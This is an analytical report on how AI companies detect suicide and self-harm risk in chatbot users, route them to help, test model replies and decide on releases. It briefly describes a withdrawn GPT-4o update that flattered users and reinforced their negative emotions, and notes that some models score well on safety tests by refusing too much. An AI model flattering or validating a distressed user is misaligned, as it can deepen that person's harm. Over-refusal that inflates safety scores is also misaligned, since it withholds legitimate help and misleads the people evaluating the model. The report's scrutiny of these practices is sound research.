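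Reviewers can correct many of the classifier's mistakes, but only if it doesn't send them too many cases. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At that scale, the error rates in the first row would produce more than ten million flags a week. OpenAI needs to review only the much smaller number of cases in which it might send an alert. Still, a small team working to a one-hour target probably needs a much stricter cut-off than a banner does, and a stricter cut-off misses more people. Those misses can be serious. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to send such alerts.

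### Classifiers for biological weapons

Developers use similar classifiers against biological weapons, but mainly to stop dangerous information from reaching the user. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that if a reply looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with human reviewers joining when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. ChatGPT's self-harm classifiers also block some replies, but blocking is not enough when the user is the person in danger.

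The biological classifiers can also intervene earlier than the moderation tool OpenAI offers for homework apps. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI screened GPT-5.6's replies as the model wrote them and could pause high-risk requests for a more capable model to review. OpenAI accepted that this would block or delay some legitimate requests. Such delays may do more harm to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts than to a biologist, because that person might take a long silence as an answer.

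Biological classifiers also have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system that Anthropic developed for this purpose. Like Ash's, it has two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system also judges each reply in the context of the whole conversation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

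The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, or one in 2,000 requests. Even if every refusal was a mistake, this shows that a classifier can be strict without getting in most people's way. But the result doesn't apply directly to self-harm, because a request for help with a weapon usually has to contain technical content that a classifier can detect, while a suicidal person may write nothing more distinctive than that she is tired. OpenAI has also said it may explore using self-harm methods like safety summaries for biology and cybersecurity.

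The larger difference is that the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to show that its biology safeguards are good enough once a model reaches the High threshold, but has no such requirement for self-harm classifiers. The framework doesn't specify that the biology safeguards must include a classifier, but OpenAI's plan for meeting the requirement includes one. OpenAI had already installed early versions as a precaution on models below the threshold, including o3.

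Companies use the word "threshold" for both a classifier's cut-off and a level of model capability. A cut-off is a setting on the classifier. If OpenAI lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, the classifier flags more messages, but the model's capabilities stay the same. OpenAI can find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold only by testing the model, and a finding that it has reached the High threshold can delay its release. When OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was tuning its thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should, it meant classifier cut-offs.

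## How a person at risk is directed to help

A classifier's flag can lead to steps ranging from showing the user a phone number to messaging a relative. The table orders these steps from least to most intrusive. It includes Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi, and Koko, a non-profit that makes free mental health tools. OpenAI's published procedure is the most intrusive, but it does not include calling the police about an adult at risk of suicide.

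| Step | Who uses it | What triggers it | Who decides | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline in the reply | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Inflection AI | Signs of distress or suicidal intent | The model | OpenAI has trained supportive replies since early 2023 |
| Banner or help message | Anthropic, OpenAI | A classifier's flag at Anthropic; requests for self-harm instructions, among other things, at OpenAI | Software | Anthropic's by December 2025 |
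| Digital safety plan | Anthropic, through Koko | The same banner | The user | Probably 2026 |
| Transfer to another model | OpenAI | Signs of acute distress | Software | 2025 |
| Human review | OpenAI | An automated flag | Software selects the case; trained staff assess it | 2025 for parental alerts, May 2026 for trusted contacts |
| Alert to a parent | OpenAI | Possible acute distress on a linked teen account | Trained staff | September 2025 |
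| Alert to a trusted contact | OpenAI | A conversation that suggests a serious safety concern | Trained staff | 7 May 2026 |
| Call to emergency services | No company known to do so as of February 2026 | OpenAI has considered it for teenagers whose parents it cannot reach | Not settled | Not begun |

### Helplines, banners and safety plans

Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade, and chatbots have adopted the practice. In August 2025, OpenAI directed people in the United States to 988, people in Britain to Samaritans, and everyone else to Find A Helpline, a directory run by ThroughLine. Claude and Pi also use ThroughLine's listings. According to Anthropic, which also consulted ThroughLine on how to respond to people in crisis, its network covers more than 170 countries. Because these chatbots share a supplier, their users can reach the same checked services, but an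 out-of-date number could also appear in all of them.

A classifier triggers Claude's banner, which can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend in distress. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner and that using the resources will not negatively affect their account. Anthropic would rather offer help unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it.

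After the banner appears, it does not reappear for about two hours, so a novelist writing about self-harm doesn't see it after every message. But a person who dismisses it while feeling low, and is in real danger an hour later, has to rely on Claude's replies to direct them to help.

The banner may also offer a safety plan, which the user writes on Koko's website in about five minutes. The user lists warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The tool is free and anonymous, requires no account and works in nine languages. Anthropic's December 2025 post mentions ThroughLine but not Koko, so the company probably added the plan later.

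A Koko safety plan offers more than a phone number, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. In clinical practice, however, a patient and a clinician write the plan together, while a Koko user writes it alone. Anthropic also says people make the best plans when they feel steadier, which is often not when a crisis banner appears. The plan may be most useful to someone who sees the banner early or is waiting for a helpline to answer.

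### Anthropic's protocol and Inflection's

Anthropic describes Claude's training and the banner in a crisis protocol a few pages long, and says it regularly reviews how it detects and responds to risk. Under these measures, only the user can bring another person into the conversation.

Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns that reach it outside automated detection, such as a report from another user or a referral from a third party. Staff assess how specific and how imminent the suicide risk is. They would presumably follow these procedures if a woman wrote to Anthropic about her brother's conversations with Claude. This is the part of the protocol in which a person at Anthropic might act, but outsiders can judge it least because Anthropic does not publish who makes the decision, how quickly, or what they can do beyond assessing the risk.

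Inflection AI's one-page *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) cites a Californian law on companion chatbots. Its first steps are similar to Anthropic's. Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local services through ThroughLine. Unlike in Anthropic's approach, Pi also interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm, and may pause the chat so that the user takes a break.

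OpenAI tells its models never to quit a conversation with a person at risk, and Anthropic wants Claude to remain supportive. Google's approach is closer to Inflection's. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, when a message has a high probability of self-harm risk, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

Inflection has a good reason to interrupt a chat in which Pi has started to reinforce someone's despair. Pausing the chat after a referral is harder to justify. Anthropic warns its users that helplines can have queues, and someone who is told to wait might return to Pi and find that it has stopped answering. Inflection does not state how long a pause lasts or whether the helpline details stay on the screen.

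### From another model to a human reviewer

OpenAI's router passes sensitive messages to another model, which is an alternative to ending a conversation that is going badly. The user can keep talking, and the transfer is less intrusive than human review because nobody else learns what they wrote. The user may get a better reply, but still has no person to talk to.

In a clinical "warm handoff", one provider puts a patient directly in touch with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As of February 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support. Six months earlier, OpenAI had written that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but that this would take time. OpenAI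 did not include the network among the safeguards it listed in May 2026.

OpenAI employs people to read some conversations, but they do not join in. These reviewers can ban a user or escalate the case for a fuller investigation when the subject is violence against others. For self-harm, the decision OpenAI describes is whether to alert someone the user knows.

### Alerts to parents

Parental controls work only after a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and change other settings, but cannot read the teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. If automated systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, the parent may receive an alert by email, text message and push notification. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it shares only the information a parent needs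 to support the teenager's safety. By November 2026, the controls also covered breaches of OpenAI's rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

Parents who have never linked their account to their teenager's get no alert, and this group probably includes many who know little about their teenager's use of ChatGPT. Failures reported in October 2026 suggest that linking accounts does not guarantee an alert either.

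A more difficult objection is the danger to a teenager with a violent parent. OpenAI withholds the transcript, so a violent father would not learn what his child had written about him, but he would know enough to start asking questions.

In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring letting teenagers choose a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. A school counsellor or an aunt could then have received the alert instead of a parent. The contact feature OpenAI launched in May 2026 is for adults only, and the company directs younger users to the parental controls. A teenager in an unsafe home may be better off with unlinked accounts and no alert.

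Google and Meta also have protections for young users. Saltz and Leibowicz list parental controls for Gemini and a teen safety approach at Meta, but describe no self-harm alert at either company. Their list is selective and dates from February 2026, so it is weak evidence that no such alert exists now.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar alert for adults, but the user chooses who receives it. The user adds a contact in the settings, and that person gets an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If the person declines or does not answer, the user can choose someone else.

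Months later, he tells ChatGPT that he intends to end his life. If OpenAI's monitoring flags the conversation, ChatGPT first warns him that it may notify his sister and suggests ways he could start talking to her himself. Trained reviewers then read the conversation. If they think the situation may be serious, his sister receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking her to check on him. The message links to advice on how to talk with him but contains nothing he wrote.

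The warning is the best part of the design because it gives the user a chance to call their trusted contact before OpenAI does anything, and lets them know that someone may read what they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review only if the user has received this warning. The user can remove the contact in settings at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether doing so after the warning would stop the alert.

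OpenAI describes what triggers an alert inconsistently. The launch announcement refers to users who may have discussed harming themselves, while the help page refers only to suicide. Under the narrower wording, a user who self-injures without wanting to die might not trigger an alert. The narrower rule may be the right policy, since self-injury and suicidal thoughts can call for different help, but users should be able to find out which rule applies before they sign up.

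The feature is also unavailable in ChatGPT's shared workspaces for businesses and universities, so a student who uses only a university account is not covered. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR (2026) in September that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

Many people who could use the feature may not know about it. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who created a new account saw none either, and when she asked ChatGPT about the feature, it first answered that she might be thinking of another app. The spokesperson said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That could be too late, because nobody can receive an alert until they have accepted the invitation.

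Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The simplest way to offer this would be to ask for a contact when someone opens an account, much as a doctor's surgery does.

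Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that ChatGPT's feature for naming a contact would reach everyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. A trained clinician can help them choose someone, but she did not think ChatGPT could do the same. Even so, she saw the feature as another opportunity for human connection, which protects people against suicide.

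### Police referrals for violence but not for self-harm

Under OpenAI's August 2025 rules, the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. But it was "currently not referring self-harm cases", because it wanted to respect users' privacy and considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

Who is in danger explains this difference better than privacy alone, because someone who confides a plan to attack a colleague is also having a private conversation. The colleague has not agreed to the danger and may not know about it. If a user is suicidal, the police would be visiting the person they are meant to protect, and the visit itself can do harm.

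Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience and others that emergency intervention without a person's consent is often fraught. It is especially risky for minority groups who are more likely to suffer police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a forced stay in a psychiatric hospital.

Suicide is also hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Sending police to everyone in that group would mostly reach people who were not about to die. An automated detector would also make mistakes, so many visits would go to people who had never been at high risk.

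A few people are in immediate danger, have nobody to contact and will not call for help themselves. For them, a frightening visit from emergency services could be better than no visit. This is a serious argument for a narrow exception, with a human deciding every case, but it does not support routine referral. OpenAI's general rule against such referrals for adults seems right, even though privacy alone does not fully justify it.

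That rule does not appear to have changed. In April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, method or time. For self-harm, it said it shows crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs users to seek emergency help themselves. Its privacy terms for Trusted Contact allow it to share information about the arrangement with authorities when necessary for safety, but this permission is not a policy of reporting suicidal users.

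OpenAI's approach to teenagers has been less settled. In *Introducing parental controls*, the company said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* quoted chief executive Sam Altman as saying that in such a case "it may be very reasonable for us to call authorities". OpenAI had no final policy at that point, and its April 2026 account of its parental alerts does not include contacting emergency services.

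OpenAI has since faced pressure to report more to the police. Altman apologised in 2026 for not alerting them to conversations connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of that year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging that number.

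Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. A similar policy on suicide could produce many more. OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so referring just one in a thousand would send the police more than 1,000 cases a week. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and to update it every six months. Separate counts for violence and self-harm would show whether OpenAI still treats the two differently in practice.

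The police may still visit a suicidal user. Helplines generally keep calls confidential, but staff may contact emergency services if they believe someone is in immediate danger. In its sample alert, OpenAI also advises a trusted contact who is worried about immediate safety to call emergency services. The man's sister would therefore have to decide whether to send someone to his door without having read the conversation that OpenAI's reviewers read, although she knows him far better than they do.

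### Privacy and hidden distress

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may do so because no person is listening. After OpenAI described its review process in August 2025, the German technology news site heise online objected in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that the company was apparently always reading along, and asked whether OpenAI scanned all conversations.

In its later documents, OpenAI responds that reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Trusted Contact adds consent and the warning before review. These protections are meaningful, but they come from the company's own rules. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots in general lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. Users often can't tell how long a company will keep their disclosures or whether it will use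 them for training.

People can also hold back what they write when they fear someone else will read it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many users don't disclose suicidal thoughts because they want to avoid an involuntary hospital stay. A teenager who knows that certain words may alert his mother could hide such thoughts from ChatGPT for a similar reason. He would then not receive a supportive reply or be directed to a helpline, and his mother would not be alerted.

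For adults, the more intrusive steps should be voluntary and explained in advance, as they largely are with Trusted Contact. Anyone who would stay silent for fear of an alert can choose not to have a contact and still see a helpline. Anthropic goes further by sending neither conversations nor account details to helplines or Koko. This makes it easier to be honest with Claude, but it also means that nobody will check on a user who ignores the banner.

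### Whether people use the help they are shown

The companies have published little about how often people contact a helpline after being shown its number. OpenAI described "encouraging engagement" with parental controls in February 2026 and "good adoption" of Trusted Contact that September, without giving numbers for either. Anthropic tells users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. This evidence is about people who reached a counsellor and does not show how many people contact one after seeing a banner.

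There are reasons to expect a large gap. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Cost, stigma, waiting lists and distrust of institutions stop many of them, and a phone number removes few of these barriers. Showing a banner is so little trouble that it is worth doing anyway, but alerting a relative needs better evidence. Lockman told NPR that she wanted to see research on Trusted Contact's effects before believing it was helping to save lives.

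Protecting users' anonymity makes some of that research difficult. Koko cannot tell Anthropic whether a particular Claude user finished a safety plan and felt better a week later, because it does not know who the user is. But a company can count how often people open a helpline link and compare wordings of the same banner without identifying anyone. OpenAI could report how many adults have an active contact, how many alerts it sends and how long its reviewers take. It could also ask contacts whether they reached the person and whether the alert helped.

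The wording of a referral may matter as much as the phone number it gives. Some crisis services use a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which people without clinical training can learn. They ask directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and then direct them to it. One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots could do the same. A chatbot could go further than a banner that only refers people to help, by asking what is stopping someone from calling and responding to the answer, whether that is the cost, fear of being hospitalized or not knowing what to say.

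## How developers test self-harm responses and what a bad result does

A chatbot has to notice that someone is in danger before it can ask what is stopping them from calling a helpline. Before releasing a model, OpenAI and Anthropic test whether it notices the danger and replies well. They publish many of the results, including some bad ones, but far less about what happens when a model does badly.

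### What OpenAI's score measures

OpenAI's usual measure for self-harm is a score called "not_unsafe". Staff put together conversations that resemble hard cases from real ChatGPT traffic, and the model under test writes the next reply. A second language model, the grader, checks whether the reply contains anything OpenAI's policy disallows. The score is the share of replies without a violation, so 0.9 means the grader found a violation in one reply out of ten.

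OpenAI scores "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions" separately, presumably drawing the same line between them as in its moderation tool.

In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm only check whether the model violated a policy. He cares most about whether the reply helps or harms the user. A reply can break no rule and still be useless to the person reading it, and a model that refused everything would score well on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes a related problem with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. Some of its high scores against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's rules) may come from refusing too much.

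OpenAI blurred this distinction in an October 2025 post, which described its updated model as 92% compliant with "desired behaviors" in hard conversations about mental health and 97% compliant on emotional reliance. These appear to be the not_unsafe scores with the last digit dropped. A reader could easily mistake a low rate of violations for a high rate of good replies. The post's self-harm score of 91%, up from 77%, matches neither of the two in the system card, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

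### GPT-5 in August and October 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The last column of the table converts the scores into violations per 100 test replies.

| Test | August score | October score | Violations per 100 replies |
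|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 12.6, then 6.7 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 19.5, then 11.0 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7, then 7.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3, then 2.4 |

The biggest gains are on mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had only just begun to test this way. It built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was likely to score poorly. Even so, 0.273 is a very low score for a model that was then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have held the model back over this score, because the test did not exist when the August version came out.

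The October model's gain on self-harm intent disappeared when OpenAI scored the August and October versions again for its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025). Both got 0.893. The gain on self-harm instructions held up, with scores of 0.858 for August and 0.943 for October, as did the large gains on the newer tests. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, but it does not explain why the older intent test gave such a different result six weeks after the update. The October model was probably better on self-harm overall, since the instructions scores and a separate review by clinicians both support this, but it is hard to tell by how much.

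### What the clinicians found

For that review, psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 responses from different models to serious mental health situations. Among the 630 responses about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The reduction was 39% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 42% for emotional reliance.

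The clinicians' results don't directly confirm the figures in the table, because their baseline is GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also gives only the reductions, not the rates behind them. A fall from 50 bad answers in 100 to 24 and a fall from 10 to about 5 are both reductions of roughly 52%, but a model that gives 24 bad answers in 100 would still be a serious worry. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but they belong to a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that it set up, and some members of the network had written ideal replies for OpenAI. It does not say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer.

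The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

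If the clinicians rated half the responses desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and OpenAI's agreement figures would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they rated 80% desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI does not publish the share rated desirable. It describes the reliability as "fair", which would be consistent with the upper part of the second range.

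Anyone who wants to base a rule on these scores needs to know what they measure. A score of 0.93 means that a grading model, applying OpenAI's reading of good practice, found no violation in 93% of the replies. It doesn't mean that clinicians would accept 93% of them, since experts differ over roughly one reply in four. Clinicians would probably agree much more often about the worst replies, such as one that encourages a suicidal person, than about whether a kind reply should have mentioned a helpline sooner. OpenAI could check this by publishing the agreement rate for severe failures separately.

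### Why the scores are not failure rates

In October 2025, the updated model violated the policy in 6.7% of replies on the intent test. OpenAI chooses the test conversations because models are likely to fail them, so this is not the rate at which suicidal users got dangerous replies. The conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds the earlier turns with bad replies from past models, so the new model has to recover from mistakes it might not have made itself. OpenAI repeats in each card that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

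The real rate is presumably lower, but the tests can't show by how much. They are useful for comparing two models on the same conversations, though only within a single card, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and conversations over time, as the two scores for the August model show.

OpenAI also measures replies in live conversations. In October it estimated that replies falling short of its desired behaviour on self-harm had become 65% less common as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. With GPT-5.1 it began reporting measurements from before the full launch. It ran A/B tests, giving some users the new model while others kept the old one, and compared how often each model gave an undesired reply in a sensitive situation. Unlike the prepared tests, A/B tests can detect changes in how people talk to a new model, such as confiding in it more because it seems warmer.

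Live testing gives imprecise results because bad replies are rare. Suppose two versions of a model each handle a million messages. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.05%, about 500 of each version's messages would contain signs of suicidal thinking. If 2% of the replies to those messages broke the rules (an invented figure), each version would give about ten bad replies. If one version gave six or fourteen instead, the difference could easily be luck. For this reason, OpenAI warned that its estimates had wide error bars.

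Early results from live use showed no change in self-harm responses for GPT-5.1 Instant and an improvement for GPT-5.1 Thinking, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI reported only the direction of the change, not how often someone who mentions suicide gets a reply that breaks the rules, which would be the most useful figure for the public. It continues these measurements after launch, when it has far more conversations to count, and uses them to decide whether a model needs further protections, such as passing some conversations to a safer model.

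### Scores for newer OpenAI models

By August 2026, OpenAI had merged its self-harm results into a single category called "self-harm (standard)". GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.844 on it, almost the same as GPT-5.3 Instant. Updates raised the score to 0.875 in May and 0.937 in June, so violations fell by more than half after release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.932. OpenAI warns against comparing results across cards, so the close match between these last two scores and the October 2025 score for self-harm intent does not show that progress stopped for a year.

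Speech needs separate tests, and a model can improve on one problem but get worse on a related one. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1, a voice model, scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for the earlier voice mode, but 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88. The decline in emotional reliance could matter as much as the improvement on self-harm for a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every evening.

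For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions as well as its words. It ran the tests without the safeguards ChatGPT adds to the model, and reported that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation.

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The model must connect the signs and calm the situation. These conversations are closer to the hardest real cases than a direct request for instructions. OpenAI ran the test with and without safety context, which brings together warning signs from separate conversations, and reported significant gains on all the sets. Astra also improved on a self-harm test for users under 18. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than its predecessor on that test, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically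 significant.

### How Anthropic tests Claude

Anthropic's simplest test uses a single message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that the model gave a harmless response to 99.28% of messages that posed a potential risk when tested without the Claude.ai system prompt, and to 100% with a near-final version of the prompt. It refused 0.09% of benign requests without the prompt and 0.45% with it. Anthropic runs these tests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin.

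These scores are so close to perfect that they barely distinguish one model from another. Results from multi-turn conversations are much less reassuring. For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including what the user wants and how they will try to get it, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Anthropic then counts the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

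| Model | Appropriate, without system prompt | Appropriate, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |

A model can score 99% on single messages and 69% on conversations partly because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If a model replied well 97% of the time, and each reply were independent of the others, only 69% of its 12-reply conversations would be free of mistakes. The conversation test is also stricter, since a model can fail by sharing too much or pushing resources on someone who isn't ready for them.

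The margins of error are wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, the 69% would come from roughly 100 conversations and the 90% from about 40. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 could therefore be due to chance, and Anthropic calls the two comparable. The system prompt has a much larger effect, which benefits people who use Claude.ai but not those who reach Claude through a business that has written no such instructions.

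Opus 5's result also looks worse than the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude became worse or the test became harder. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios without a system prompt, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic routinely updates its tests, which it says changes the scores of older models, and it did not include Opus 4.5 in the table for Opus 5.

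Another December test used real conversations between users and older Claude models, which users had shared through a feedback button. The older models had sometimes handled these conversations badly. Each tested model had to continue from the middle, treating the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Real conversations are valuable here because people in crisis may not talk like the users a Claude model simulates. Anthropic's self-harm results for Opus 5 do not include this test.

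Google publishes less detail. Its model cards for the Gemini 3 generation combine automated safety results for its content policies and report them as changes from an earlier model, with no separate score for self-harm. A model could become worse at handling suicidal users while the combined figure stayed the same.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest example of OpenAI acting on a model's everyday behaviour is its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

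In its account of the episode, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the prepared tests looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

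OpenAI then promised to change its safety review so that problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, would formally count as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions if necessary, even when the A/B tests looked good. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to a release condition that could cover conversations about suicide. The promise was broad, and OpenAI did not say how bad a problem would have to be or who would decide.

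### What happened to later models with poor results

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 six months later shows how much discretion the promise left the company. By then OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to the tests it runs before every release, alongside its older tests for self-harm. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October model on both new tests. Its mental health score fell from 0.944 to 0.883, which doubled the share of violations. Its emotional reliance score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, which roughly quadrupled the share of violations. Early live results also suggested, with low confidence, a decline on emotional reliance. On self-harm prompts that included an image, GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 0.976 to 0.936.

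OpenAI released both models. It said it was working on the image problem, would keep investigating mental health after launch, and that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better on emotional reliance than the August version of GPT-5. The last claim is true, but the August version is a low standard because it scored only 0.688 on the same test, and users had since had a better model.

There is a case for OpenAI's decision to release the model. GPT-5.1 Instant improved slightly on both written self-harm tests, and the live results on mental health gave weak evidence of improvement. Blocking a release over every decline would also withhold the new model's improvements. Still, the poor results were on subjects that OpenAI had singled out for attention two weeks earlier, and OpenAI responded with further work rather than a delay.

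Anthropic has mostly responded to poor results by changing the system prompt. Its policy experts read the Opus 5 transcripts and found that the model's replies to people at risk were often too long, which could overwhelm someone who was struggling. The model sometimes gave too much detail, speculated about diagnoses, or validated a person's fears about seeking help while trying to persuade them to seek it. In conversations about self-injury, some of its advice relied on strategies that clinicians dispute.

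After a poor test result, Anthropic rewrote the Claude.ai prompt before the release to tell the model to be brief where appropriate, leave out dangerous details and remember that it cannot diagnose anyone. Anthropic says this meaningfully reduced the problems.

However, the fix covers only Claude.ai, and the experts saw these problems mainly in the version that businesses build on. Anthropic encourages those businesses to add comparable safeguards but does not require them to. Claude Mythos 5, which had the lowest score in the table, is not available on Claude.ai, so the prompt does not help its users.

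Anthropic had handled earlier models the same way. It reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, said that prompt changes had largely addressed them, and left training improvements to future releases. In September 2026, Anthropic found mixed results for Mythos 5.1 across its safety tests as a whole, and again found that the Claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

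Changing the prompt is quick and, judging by the scores, seems to work well. Keeping a model from the public for months would be a mistake when a page of instructions removes most of the problem. But if the company habitually repairs each model with instructions, it has less reason to fix the training, which every other product built on Claude depends on.

### Set beside the frontier procedure

The table compares these practices with the four features of the frontier procedure, using OpenAI's rules on biological weapons as the example.

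| Feature | OpenAI on biological weapons | OpenAI on self-harm | Anthropic on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | Test scores that suggest High or Critical capability | A "safety bar" with no number attached | No required score given with the Opus 5 results |
| Named decision body | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Safety review before release; no body named in the GPT-5.1 card | Policy experts review transcripts; no body named as deciding |
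| Required safeguard | Sufficient safeguards before a High model's release | Tests before each release; no safeguard tied to a score | Changes to the prompt, made by choice |
| Published reason | Public summary of the safeguards and the decision | Declines reported, with short comparisons | Weaknesses and repairs described |

The contrast in thresholds is sharpest within the Astra card. OpenAI treats a score of 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments as a sign of High capability, and GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. On a harder test of predicting how well engineered virus shells package their contents, the Critical figure is 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528. These numbers don't settle a model's capability level by themselves, but a reader can compare each score with its threshold. On self-harm, OpenAI writes that its tests ensure the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar" but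 gives no number for that bar, so a reader can't tell whether a model that scored 0.844 cleared it easily, only just, or not at all.

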